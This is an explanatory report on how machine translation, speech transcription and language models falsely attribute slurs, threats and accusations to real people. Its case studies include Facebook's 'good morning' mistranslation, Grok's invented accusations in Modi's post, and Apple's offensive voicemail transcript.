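# When machine translation, transcription and text generation put harmful words in a person's mouth

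## How software comes to misreport what a person said

Software that translates, transcribes, summarises or completes text sometimes attributes a threat, slur, sexual remark or accusation to a real person who never said it. This usually happens by accident, when the system makes an error and the reader sees it presented as the person's words.

Suppose Marta comments in Spanish on a neighbour's photograph of a dog, writing *Qué perra más bonita* ("what a pretty dog"). *Perra* is the ordinary word for a female dog, but it is also an insult for a woman. The website's software translates the comment as "What a pretty bitch", and the neighbour, who doesn't read Spanish, sees that under Marta's name. Marta may never find out, because the site still shows her the Spanish.

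The source is what a person said or wrote before any software processed it, such as Marta's Spanish comment. The output is the text the software produced and presented as the person's words, such as the English line. False attribution means presenting words as a person's own when that person did not say or write them.

### How the systems choose words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many writing assistants, produce text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model computes a probability for each possible next word, including 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the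 longer text. If the task is to summarise a speech, the speech is part of the text that comes before the summary, but nothing in the loop itself checks whether anyone said the sentences it produces.

A translation model works in much the same way, except that it has learned from pairs of sentences, each matched with its translation. One component, the encoder, converts the source sentence into a numerical representation. Another, the decoder, produces the output word by word. If $x$ stands for the source and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the words of the output, the model computes at each step

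$$P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x),$$

the probability of the next word given both the source and the words already produced. The source ties the output to what the person said. The earlier words push it towards whatever usually comes next in the target language. Often the two agree. But a single source word can have several translations, and then context has to decide: Jurafsky and Martin give the English "bass", which is *lubina* in Spanish if it is a fish and *bajo* if it is an instrument. Marta's *perra* poses the same problem, with more to lose. A large language model can translate too, if the user's instruction asks for a translation, so the boundary between the kinds of system is not sharp.

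Speech recognition automatically converts speech into text, so it starts from a recording instead of a source sentence. The encoder-decoder recognisers that Jurafsky and Martin describe cut the sound into short slices, typically one every ten milliseconds, and produce text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. Some systems add a separate language model to choose between candidate transcripts. It scores each candidate by how probable the sentence is as plain text, without using the audio, so the system can choose a common phrase over the less common one that the speaker used. Recognisers can also reproduce patterns in their training data. The developers of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, noticed that early versions tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of the training transcripts had included speakers'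 names.

Transcription systems can output a word even when its sound is missing from the recording. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems by replacing the audio of a given word with silence and measuring how far the word's probability fell. Depending on the system, 33 to 49 per cent of correctly transcribed single words were at most twice as probable with the intact audio as with the silenced audio. The researchers then let the systems transcribe the edited recordings freely. Among the fifth of targets (words or short phrases) that depended least on their own audio, 76 to 83 per cent still appeared in the transcript, compared with about 1 per cent among the fifth that depended most.

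These words were correct, so the experiment did not measure errors, and Sailor and colleagues do not conclude that context alone produced them. Still, a system that can restore a missing word from its surroundings can presumably also supply a word that nobody spoke. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of words a system gets wrong, is of little use for detecting this risk, because across the systems and test sets it showed no evident relation to how weakly the correct words depended on their audio.

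### Why fluent output carries no sign that it is wrong

The probabilities these systems assign to words measure how well each word fits the source and the text so far, not whether the person said it. Most readers never see them. The systems produce mistaken sentences by the same procedure as correct ones, and both have the same grammar and confident tone.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models make errors and so rarely admit doubt. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of producing errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on the apparently easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. When facts follow no pattern, a model cannot sort them reliably, so it produces errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has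 had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact wording of a remark seems to be the same kind of fact, since no one can work out a politician's exact words from the politician's views. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language, whether or not it works by predicting the next word. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a model scores better by guessing.

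Readers are poorly placed to make up for this. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, half of them faulty, and asked which of two pictures each message described. Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors, not even clumsy English. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed wrong meaning. Only the 36 highly proficient visitors detected both. When a mistranslation pointed to the wrong picture, the two less proficient groups chose the right one less often. The messages were harmless ones about museum exhibits, and the study did not test whether a sudden insult from a friendly neighbour would arouse more suspicion, as it might well do.

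Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), found that users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning. The review *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) also reports that clumsy wording lowers trust more, although wrong meaning can mislead more. Fluent wording can mislead professionals too. When Al Sharou and Specia asked translators to mark serious errors for *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (2022), some of the disagreements arose because a translator had read only a fluent translation without checking the source.

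### Four routes to the same result

Harmful words can get into the output in four ways:

- Wrong word choice: the system picks the wrong equivalent for something the person did say, as when "band of brothers" becomes "band of bastards", an example from Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*.
- Hallucination: the output is fluent but the source does not support it, as when Specia has "What is the problem?" acquire the extra question "Not enough sex?"
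- Misheard sound: the recogniser takes real speech for similar-sounding words, so that "sheet" might come out as an obscenity.
- Paraphrase presented as a quotation: the software restates a person's views in new wording and the result appears in quotation marks, as with the false quotation credited to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre.

A single output can combine a mishearing with invented text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on a recording that contained only the words "pick the bread and peanut butter". The transcript began with a mishearing, "Take the bread and add butter", and continued with an invented instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. A later run produced the same mishearing, followed by different invented text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

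Koenecke and colleagues define hallucination as text that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source input". Kalai and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any plausible falsehood. False attribution depends on the source, so even a true sentence is a hallucination if the transcript credits it to someone who did not say it. The clearest case is a recording without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of such a recording is empty, so any text is hallucinated. The paper cites tests by Barański and colleagues in which the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of these recordings.

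### What counts as toxic, added and critical

Toxic language here means slurs, insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit wording. Researchers often use word lists to detect it automatically. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, a study by Meta and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, used lists of profanities, common insults, pornographic and hate-speech terms, some words that bullies use, and some names for body parts. Such lists are easy to inspect, but they are poor at detecting threats, which can consist entirely of ordinary words, as in "Attack them."

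Added toxicity is toxic language in the output that has no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that it came from both wrong word choice and hallucination. Their translation model turned the English word "gangly", which described a child, into the Catalan *malparit*, roughly "bastard". It also turned "I love being chubby" into a French sentence ending in *chatte*, a vulgar sexual term that can also mean a female cat, though nothing in the English corresponds to it. To tell such cases apart, they measured source contribution, which is how much the output depended on the source rather than on the words already produced. In their examples, it was highest for a correct translation, lower for the Catalan error and lowest for the French one.

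Critical error is the broadest of these terms. Al Sharou and Specia apply it to translations in which "the meaning in the target text deviates drastically from the source text", so that they can mislead and may have consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or finances. Their legal example is the 2017 arrest of a Palestinian worker over a mistranslated "good morning". Many critical errors contain no toxic language, as in Specia's example of a meeting that moves from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

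One of the seven categories of critical error in Al Sharou and Specia's scheme is "deviation in toxicity", which covers toxic language that the translation adds, drops, changes or leaves untranslated. Of these, added toxicity is the kind that makes a speaker sound worse than they did in the source. Deciding what is critical still takes judgement. The translators in their study agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a critical error, but less well on which kind it was.

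An offensive output can be accurate. If a man writes an obscene complaint, an equally obscene translation is correct, and Specia's guidelines tell annotators not to mark it as an error. According to a Meta study quoted in Slator's *Meta Toxicity in Multilingual MT at Scale*, systems should translate toxic language adequately and add none of their own. Toning down a real threat would also misreport what the person said.

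Deliberate forgery is outside the subject of this report, because a forger who fakes a recording gets the output they wanted. Abuse that a chatbot produces in its own name is also outside it, because nobody else appears to have said it, though it may hurt the user. It falls within the subject if an application sends the same words as a message from a real person.

### Why the supposed speaker is harmed differently

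Onlookers can blame a person for an insult, even one that software has falsely attributed to them. Marta paid her neighbour a compliment, but the neighbour feels insulted and Marta gets the blame. Neither has done anything wrong, but the insult seems to reflect only on Marta's character.

Readers give unusual weight to a person's own words because they treat them as evidence that the person has supplied. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991) dealt with a human version of the problem. The journalist Janet Malcolm had put long passages in quotation marks and credited them to the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who denied having said many of them. The Court quoted a reviewer who called Masson a "grandiose egoist" and stressed that this was not Malcolm's verdict: "His own words reveal this psychological profile." If Malcolm had used the phrase herself, readers could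 have put it down to her dislike of Masson, but they could not do so when the evidence appeared to be his own words.

Koenecke and colleagues distinguish the harms of false transcripts in a similar way. A hallucinated passage can misrepresent the speaker, put false information into a formal record, such as the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call, or harm the reader directly, for instance by sending a child to an invented website. Unlike a person who is insulted, a misreported speaker may learn of the words only when someone acts on them. To prove they never said them, the speaker needs the original message or recording, which someone else may have.

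## How machine translation adds threats, insults and accusations

Translation software can turn a harmless message into a threat by misreading a single letter or choosing the wrong sense of a word that has two. In other cases, the output has almost nothing to do with the source. Even rare errors add up on large platforms. Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day in 2017, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*, so one harmful error in every million posts would have meant 4,500 a day. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, as Colliander (2026) reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*.

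### The 2017 arrest over "good morning"

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photograph of himself at work in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) describes him smiling beside a bulldozer with a cup of coffee and a cigarette. The caption was one Arabic word, يصبحهم, short for a colloquial wish that God give people a good morning. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them" and into English as "hurt them".

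Several civilians complained to the police about the post, according to a Jerusalem Post report that Quartz cites. The officers relied on the automatic translation. Attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before, so the photograph seemed to confirm the threat, although with the caption translated correctly, it showed only a man at work. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go. He deleted the post and declined to speak to Magid's newspaper.

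Most of these details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which broke the story. An AFP report, *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), noted that police confirmed only the mistaken arrest, the suspicion of incitement and the release, and would not confirm or deny the rest. The claim that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest therefore depends on Haaretz. The police said they released the man "immediately", but Haaretz reported that it took a few hours. The mistranslation itself is not in doubt, because a screenshot of it circulated and Facebook admitted the error.

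Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* printed a statement from Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group. Ayan admitted that the company's systems had "misinterpreted what this individual posted" and wrote that such mistakes "might happen from time to time". Ayan apologised to the man and his family and said that Facebook had taken steps to deal with "this particular issue", but did not say what the issue was.

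### How a greeting could become a threat

Haaretz's explanation made little sense. The newspaper reported Arabic speakers as saying that the "English transliteration used by Facebook" was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". (A transliteration is a word respelled in another alphabet.) In *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the author asked why translating Arabic would involve an English transliteration at all, and suspected "a human misunderstanding of the computer misunderstanding". One reader suggested that Facebook's software didn't have enough examples of Arabic matched with Hebrew, so it had translated the caption into English first and then into Hebrew. This common technique would explain why the two outputs were so alike. But as the blog's author replied, it does not make sense of Haaretz's sentence, since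 nobody would describe an English translation as "not an actual word in Arabic".

The comments under the post are more informative than most of the news coverage, because several of the commenters could read Arabic and worked from the screenshot. They proposed three ways in which the software might have arrived at a threat:

| What the system may have treated the caption as | Difference from the caption | Meaning |
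|---|---|---|
| يذبحهم | one letter replaced | "slaughters them" |
| يصبهم | one letter missing | "hurts them" |
| يصبحهم | none | a rare dictionary sense, "attacks them in the morning" |

Magid also reported that one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them", which fits the second row best. The "slaughter" theory was popular at the time, but one commenter pointed out that a system that had found the common verb for slaughter should have produced "slaughter", not the vaguer "hurt". Another commenter defended the theory by noting that the Hebrew verb in the screenshot shares its root letters with the Hebrew word for a terrorist attack, but that requires an extra step for which there is no evidence. The commenter who found the rare dictionary sense had never come across it before and thought it very odd that software would choose it. The missing-letter explanation needs the fewest assumptions,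 though that does not prove it right.

Letters can go missing in this way because translation models break unfamiliar words into fragments that also occur in other words. The encoder builds a numerical representation of the word from those fragments and the surrounding text. A rare word can get nearly the same representation as a common word that shares most of its letters, and the decoder then produces the common word's translation. Surrounding text would often correct the mistake, but this caption had none. One Language Log commenter wrote that Google's and Microsoft's systems were making similar errors at the time, producing translations that fitted a word one letter away from the real one. Typing errors, dialect forms and unusual inflections typically triggered these errors.

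The caption was a dialect form. A commenter suspected that the greeting is more common in speech than in formal Arabic, so it might not have appeared in the software's training texts. Ayan had described the general difficulty that August, saying that Facebook posts contain "a lot of informal language and slang acronyms" (quoted in Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation*, 2017). Google Translate also mistranslated the caption, but harmlessly, as "become them". Quartz connected this with the idea of day "becoming". A simpler explanation is that Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, and with different vowels the same letters spell an ordinary verb meaning "becomes".

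Facebook appears never to have published the cause of the error. According to a report from the time in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have done harm, the company was investigating. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) retold the story nine years later and reported only the apology and the admission of error.

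Facebook's software still produces strange translations from less widely used languages. In September 2026 the BBC's Welsh-language news service posted a story there about two farmers who had completed *her gneifio eithriadol*, "an exceptional shearing challenge". *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026) reproduces Facebook's English version, which said the farmers had finished "an ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money "to remember two of the victims". *Eithriadol* looks a little like *ethnig*, the Welsh for "ethnic", so this may be another lookalike error. The word "victims" is harder to explain, since the story was about a sheep-shearing marathon for charity. Together, "ethnic" and "victims" wrongly suggest that the story involved ethnic violence.

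### Names that also look like words

Names are a problem for translation software because there are too many to learn and their syllables often mean something else. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020, Facebook's translations from Burmese into English gave his name as "Mr Shithole". The error was most noticeable on the official page of his host, Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, where the insult appeared as her own words. One of the translated announcements in Frontier Myanmar's *IT happens* was "Mr Shithole, President of China arrives at 4 PM".

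This time Facebook did give a cause. It said that its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and had guessed at a translation, and that similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" also came out as "shithole". Language Log's *President Shithole* reprints the Reuters report of this explanation and includes a reconstruction by the linguist Julian Wheatley. In Burmese, the president's name sounds roughly like *shi-kyin-phyin*. Wheatley found a similar-sounding string, *chi-kyin-phin*, whose syllables mean "shit", "excrement" and "anus". On this account, the system treated the name after "Mister" as the ordinary words it resembled.

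Wheatley thought that this "still seems a bit far-fetched", and Facebook's own tests give some reason to agree. If other words with the same opening syllable also produced the obscenity, a resemblance across all three syllables may not have been necessary. The decoder might instead have started to spell the name in English letters, reached "Shi" and added a fragment that often follows those letters. Facebook's statement does not establish which explanation is correct. In either case, Facebook's system turned a name into an ordinary word, an error that Google's system did not make when given the same language.

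Facebook's Burmese translation could also make hateful posts look harmless. In 2018 Reuters found that it had translated a post calling for the killing of Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". People reading Burmese posts in English therefore could not rely on the translation to tell who was being abusive. Facebook withdrew the feature for a time after the report.

A machine-translated name can cause trouble even when it isn't obscene. In February 2025 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ran into trouble over how its AI subtitles, which relied on Google Translate, handled the name of the Senkaku Islands. Japan controls the islands, and China claims them under a different name. The Professional Interpreter calls the result a "politically explosive mistake" and says it forced NHK to discontinue the service. Such mistakes are especially awkward in subtitles because viewers take the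 text as the words of the person on screen.

### Neutral words with offensive translations

Machine translation can also get familiar words wrong. In October 2017 Ann James, a black American theatre director in Shanghai, messaged her Chinese colleagues in English to say that she was running late. She read their replies through the translation feature of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, which translated one as a statement that she was late, with the N-word in place of her name. The colleague had written *hei laowai*, "black foreigner", which Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating 'Black Foreigner' as N-Word* describes as a neutral term.

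*WeChat in Racism Storm, Translates 'Black Foreigner' into N-Word* (2017), the *That's* article that broke the story, reported tests in which WeChat translated the Chinese for "black foreigner" neutrally in some sentences and as the slur in others. Sixth Tone ran its own tests later the same day and found the same thing. The slur tended to appear when the sentence also contained a negative word such as "late" or "lazy".

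That pattern suggests that both the neutral phrase and the slur were available as translations of *hei laowai*, and that the surrounding complaint led the system to choose the slur. Presumably the slur had appeared with complaints more often than with neutral remarks in the text from which the system learned. James asked, "Why is that word even in the translator?" WeChat said that it used neural machine translation, apologised and announced that it had fixed the problem, but it did not explain how the slur got in.

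This case also shows that a shortage of training text does not explain every error, since Chinese and English are two of the best-documented languages in the world. A larger collection of human writing contains more examples of the right translation, but also more prejudice. Context should help a system choose between the meanings of a word, but here it made the choice worse.

James doubted that her colleague would use such a word and, unlike the Israeli police, she checked with a friend who could read the original, who confirmed that it was neutral. The colleague was shocked to learn how the message had been translated, and James told the colleague that she knew the software was to blame. It helped that she knew the person and that the output was so crude, because a politer racist remark might have been easier to believe.

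Around the same time, a mother in El Paso, Texas, posted a photograph of her children on Facebook and called them *Mexicanitos*, an affectionate word meaning roughly "little Mexicans". Quartz reports that Facebook translated the word as "wetbacks", a slur for Mexican immigrants. The translation kept the reference to Mexicans but lost the affection, so the mother appeared to insult her own children.

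### A death assigned to the wrong person

A machine translation can get most of the words right and still make a false statement if it gets the relationships between them wrong. On 15 July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote on Instagram in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Orie reported in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* that Meta's translation of the post said Siddaramaiah himself had died.

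NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, published the output. It begins "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." and then starts a new sentence, in which someone "took darshan" of (respectfully viewed) Saroja Devi's body. Nearly every element of the real message is there, but the software seems to have treated the full stop after the actress's initial as the end of a sentence and applied "passed away" to the wrong person.

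Kannada grammar makes the second mistake understandable. Kannada puts the description before the noun, so "the actress who passed away yesterday" becomes something like "the yesterday-passed-away actress". If the chief minister's name opened the sentence, "passed away" would have come soon after it and before the actress. A system that followed the word order but missed the grammar would report that the chief minister had died.

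The translation contained no toxic language, but it was still a critical error. Siddaramaiah warned the public that such translations were "often inaccurate" and called them especially dangerous in official communication. According to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025), his media adviser had written to Meta on 16 July, and the state government asked the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault.

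### Statements with no basis in the source

A bilingual reader can trace the harmful words in all these cases, except perhaps the Welsh one, to something in the source, but cannot do so with hallucinations. In 2023 an Instagram user's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". 404 Media reported that when he pressed "See translation", the profile became "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom".

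He then tried the Arabic phrase without the English word or the flag, and Instagram translated it correctly as "Thank God", so the system did not simply have the wrong translation for the phrase. The accusation appeared only when the phrase was combined with "Palestinian" and the flag. Most likely the model had learned from text in which "terrorists" often followed "Palestinian", and it added the word here because there was so little else to translate. The second half of the output, about fighting for freedom, also reads like a continuation and matches nothing in the profile.

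Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised for a problem that had "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". According to 404 Media, six days later Meta had still not said what went wrong. The word "terrorists" insulted a group, and it also appeared in the user's description of himself, on a page where strangers look to find out who he is.

### Grok and Modi's message to the Maldives

The most elaborate case so far involves a large language model. On 27 January 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a message on X to thank Mohamed Muizzu, the president of the Maldives, for his good wishes on India's Republic Day. Modi's post was in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. X offers translations by Grok, its built-in AI model, and users noticed that Grok's version bore little resemblance to the post. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*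 printed both texts, which compare as follows:

| Subject | Modi's message | Grok's output | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | India's 77th Republic Day | India's "77th Independence Day" | Factual error |
| Events | None mentioned | Celebrations in the Maldives, with its government taking part | Invented, but not damaging |
| Relations | The two countries will go on working together | The Maldivian government "involved in the anti-India campaigns" | Invented accusation |
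| Closing | Wishes the people of the Maldives prosperity and happiness | The government "at the forefront of the protests" | Invented accusation |

The accusations are far more serious than the confusion of the two holidays, which IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, called "a grave factual error". In the translation, Modi answers a friendly greeting by accusing the sender's government of hostility to India, and a reader who didn't know Dhivehi had no means of correcting that. The holiday mistake would have been a minor embarrassment on its own, since India celebrates both days and a reader who knew the date could have corrected it.

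The number 77, India, the Maldives and a national holiday all carry over from the source in some form, and two Dhivehi words apparently do too. The output opens with "Sukuriyya", almost certainly the Dhivehi for "thank you", left untranslated. Two sentences later it has become a name, in "This Sukuriya government". The next words, "Raayithun Majlis", resemble the name of the Maldivian parliament, the People's Majlis, and Modi's message did mention the people of both countries. The model seems to have recovered a few words and written a political news item around them.

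Neither NDTV nor IANS reported any explanation or other response from X, so the origin of the accusation can only be inferred. Muizzu came to power in 2023 after promising to remove Indian troops from the Maldives, and much writing about the two countries since then has dealt with that dispute. A model that relied only weakly on the source text would tend to produce what such writing usually contains. In that case, source contribution should be low.

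IANS attributed its text of the output to "a leading portal", so it is not an independent source for the wording. Deccan Chronicle also described the false holiday and the invented campaigns, and users' screenshots circulated widely. None of these reports mentions a protest from the Maldives. News organisations published Modi's real message beside the false one within hours, an advantage the construction worker lacked.

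### Older translation models and large language models

These incidents involve several generations of software. Until August 2017 Facebook still relied partly on phrase-based translation, which splits a sentence into short phrases, finds a learned translation for each and joins the results. Such a system typically copies an unknown word into the output unchanged, so the reader can see that it wasn't translated. The neural models that replaced it build a translation from fragments, without leaving a visible gap. Police arrested the construction worker about two months after Facebook completed the change. The new software may have contributed to the error, but nobody has shown that the older software would have translated his caption better.

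Large language models are often better at ambiguous words because they can use more of the context. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a document that mentioned "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. Years earlier, Google Translate had produced *asma de la cadera*, "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT recognised the abbreviation even without the rest of the document. This ability should also help with Marta's *perra*, if the website gives the model some sign that the photograph shows a dog.

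They may also be more likely to add things. In October 2026 the Swedish website Textmaskinen had three systems translate three short texts for an imaginary online shop into English, and published the results in *DeepL gjorde minst fel när AI-översättning testades* (2026). Google Translate took idioms literally and changed the meaning of a sentence in the terms of sale. ChatGPT got the meaning right but added words that made the text sound more like advertising. DeepL, a dedicated translation service, made no errors of meaning. Three texts are very weak evidence, Swedish and English are an easy pair to translate between, and added sales talk is very different from an added accusation.

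The two kinds of system share some faults. The French obscenity that Costa-jussà and colleagues traced to hallucination came from a conventional translation model, and Grok's output contained an older kind of fault, the untranslated "Sukuriyya", which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Grok's output differed in how much it invented and how coherent the inventions were. A run of sentences about a government, its campaigns and its protests looks like an opinion, so readers are less likely to suspect a mistake than when one bad word appears in an otherwise sensible sentence.

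X has made Grok's translations harder to avoid. It began replacing Google Translate with Grok in June 2025, and Social Media Today later reported that most languages had support "at least to some degree", so support for languages like Dhivehi may be limited. In April 2026, three months after the Modi incident, X extended automatic translation to all its users. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the translations had "improved substantially over the last couple months" and that users could turn them off, Social Media Today reported. When a translation appears without the reader pressing a button for it, it is easier to forget that software wrote it and that the author wrote something else.

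## How speech transcription adds slurs and sexual remarks

Transcription software can make a speaker sound offensive by mistaking one word for another or by inserting made-up text where there is a pause, background noise or unclear speech. A mistaken word usually sounds like what the person said, so someone who plays the recording can often work out what happened, but a made-up sentence may match nothing in the recording.

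### How a harmless word becomes an offensive one

Older recognisers calculated separately how well each candidate fitted the sound and how probable it was as language. They chose the words $W$ with the highest value of

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W),$$

where $A$ is the audio. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves, estimated from text alone. Suppose a muffled recording fits "crab" twice as well as "crap", but the language model rates "crap" three times as probable in that sentence. The product is then one and a half times as large for "crap", so "crap" goes into the transcript. Modern recognisers combine the two in a single model, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026).

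Several offensive words differ from harmless ones by a single sound. The sounds *b* and *p* use the same lip movement and differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. The same difference separates *g* from *k*. A poor microphone or a noisy room can easily obscure this difference.

Transcription errors are common even in good conditions. Harrington and colleagues tested a modified version of Whisper on conversations with thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, who sat in a quiet room with microphones round their necks. They gave the software one voice at a time because recognisers also tend to confuse speakers, which matters most in court transcripts. Errors still made up about 10 per cent of the output. Most were substitutions, and most of those sounded like the original but changed its meaning, as when "music or radio" became "music already". With so many substitutions, some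 will produce offensive words by chance.

### The garage's invitation

In March 2025 Louise Littlejohn, a 66-year-old woman from Dunfermline in Scotland, received a voicemail from a Land Rover garage where she had once bought a car. Her iPhone transcribed it automatically. The transcript asked whether she had "been able to have sex" and went on to call her a "piece of ****", in the censored version that appeared in BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail*. The BBC listened to the recording, confirmed that it was an ordinary business call and published the caller's words. Some passages correspond closely:

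| What the caller said | Apple's transcript |
|---|---|
| "to see if you have received your invite to our new car" | "to see if you have received an invite on your car" |
| "between the sixth and tenth of March" | "been able to have sex" |
| "suitable for yourself" | "trouble with yourself" |
| "be interested in, feel free to give me a call" | "be interesting you piece of **** give me a call" |

BBC News suggested that "sex" came from "sixth" but found the transcript too jumbled to explain much more. In both the message and the transcript, something like "interested" comes before the insult and "give me a call" after it, so the insult seems to have replaced "feel free to". "Feel free" has the same long vowel as "piece".

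Peter Bell, an Edinburgh University professor who specialises in speech technology, listened to the recording for BBC News. He pointed out that the message came over a telephone line, with noise in the background, and that the caller sounded as if he was reading from a script. Bell thought the Scottish accent might have contributed, but said speech recognisers no longer had trouble with it in ideal conditions. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Scottish Grandmother Receives Offensive Message due to Apple AI Transcription Error* (2025) mentions only one cause, the accent, which the BBC's article played down.

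Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations, for example by having someone with a different accent leave the same message over the same line. There is some reason to suspect accent. Harrington and colleagues describe an earlier study in which recognisers did worse with West Yorkshire speakers than with speakers of standard southern English, and many of the errors reflected local pronunciation. One system turned "a bit of dessert" into "a bit of Giza". But West Yorkshire and Scottish accents differ, and the study didn't cover Apple's software.

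Bell also asked why the system would "output that kind of content" at all. Part of the answer must be that people do say such things, and a recogniser that could never produce an insult would transcribe them wrongly. Apple and the garage declined to comment. Littlejohn first suspected a scam, then recognised the area code and found the message funny. She said the garage was not to blame and did not know it was leaving insulting messages.

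A few weeks earlier, when some iPhone users said "racist", Apple's dictation feature had briefly displayed "Trump" before correcting it. AP (2025) reported that this could happen with other words containing an *r* sound, and that Apple was fixing the fault. Apart from the *r*, the two words sound so different that a simple mishearing is not a very convincing explanation.

### Slurs in captions

On 7 February 2024, Delta College in Stockton, California, held a forum for local election candidates and recorded it on Zoom. Anthony Silva, a former mayor who was running for the city council, mentioned Knickerbocker Drive while talking about crime and poor street lighting. Zoom's automatic captions replaced "Knickerbocker" with the N-word. The start of the street's name differs from the slur mainly in having a *k* instead of a *g*, so the software probably confused the two sounds.

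According to King's *Delta College's overlooked 'honest' mistake*, the college posted the recording on 12 February, and it also appeared on the website of the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. King, who had missed the event, watched the recording on 22 February and saw the slur beside the video. Before the college corrected the transcript on 26 February, Zoom had switched on a profanity filter for the college's account, but the slur remained in the existing transcript.

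A college spokesman said that the IT department corrected the error as soon as it learned of it, and that staff made too many recordings each day to check the transcripts. That is a fair point, but without those checks, a candidate for public office depended on a viewer to notice and report the slur. King mentions nobody who blamed Silva. Hearing viewers could tell from the recording that he had named a street, but deaf viewers, who need captions most, could not.

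Video editors have made similar complaints. In *Auto transcription/caption feature generates slur* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a customer wrote that Premiere had captioned the words "link up" as a racial slur. The customer noticed because they proofread every caption. Adobe's product manager for speech recognition replied the same day and offered to test the audio. Another customer reported a similar error in March 2026. We can't tell from two users' accounts how often the software does this.

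### Captions on children's videos

Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) looked for such errors systematically in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*. They collected 7,013 English-language videos from 24 popular children's channels on YouTube, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. For each video, they compared YouTube's captions, which Google's software produces, with a transcript from Amazon's commercial service.

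The researchers started with a list of 1,301 words unsuitable for children. Many of these can be innocent, such as "ho" in a video about Santa Claus, so they picked out 16 that were unambiguously inappropriate. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of the 16 words in at least one of their two transcripts. Two people then listened to the audio for 100 randomly chosen passages containing any of five of the worst words, and found that none of those words had been spoken.

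Most of the errors slightly changed words that are common in children's programmes. "Crab" and "craft" both became "crap", and a toy's "beach towel" became a "bitch towel". In one story, encouragement to be "strong and brave like Heracles" became "strong and rape". In another, the name of a train called Duck became an obscenity in the phrase "tries as hard as Duck". The rest of the sentence was often correct, which made the false word look more like something the presenter had said.

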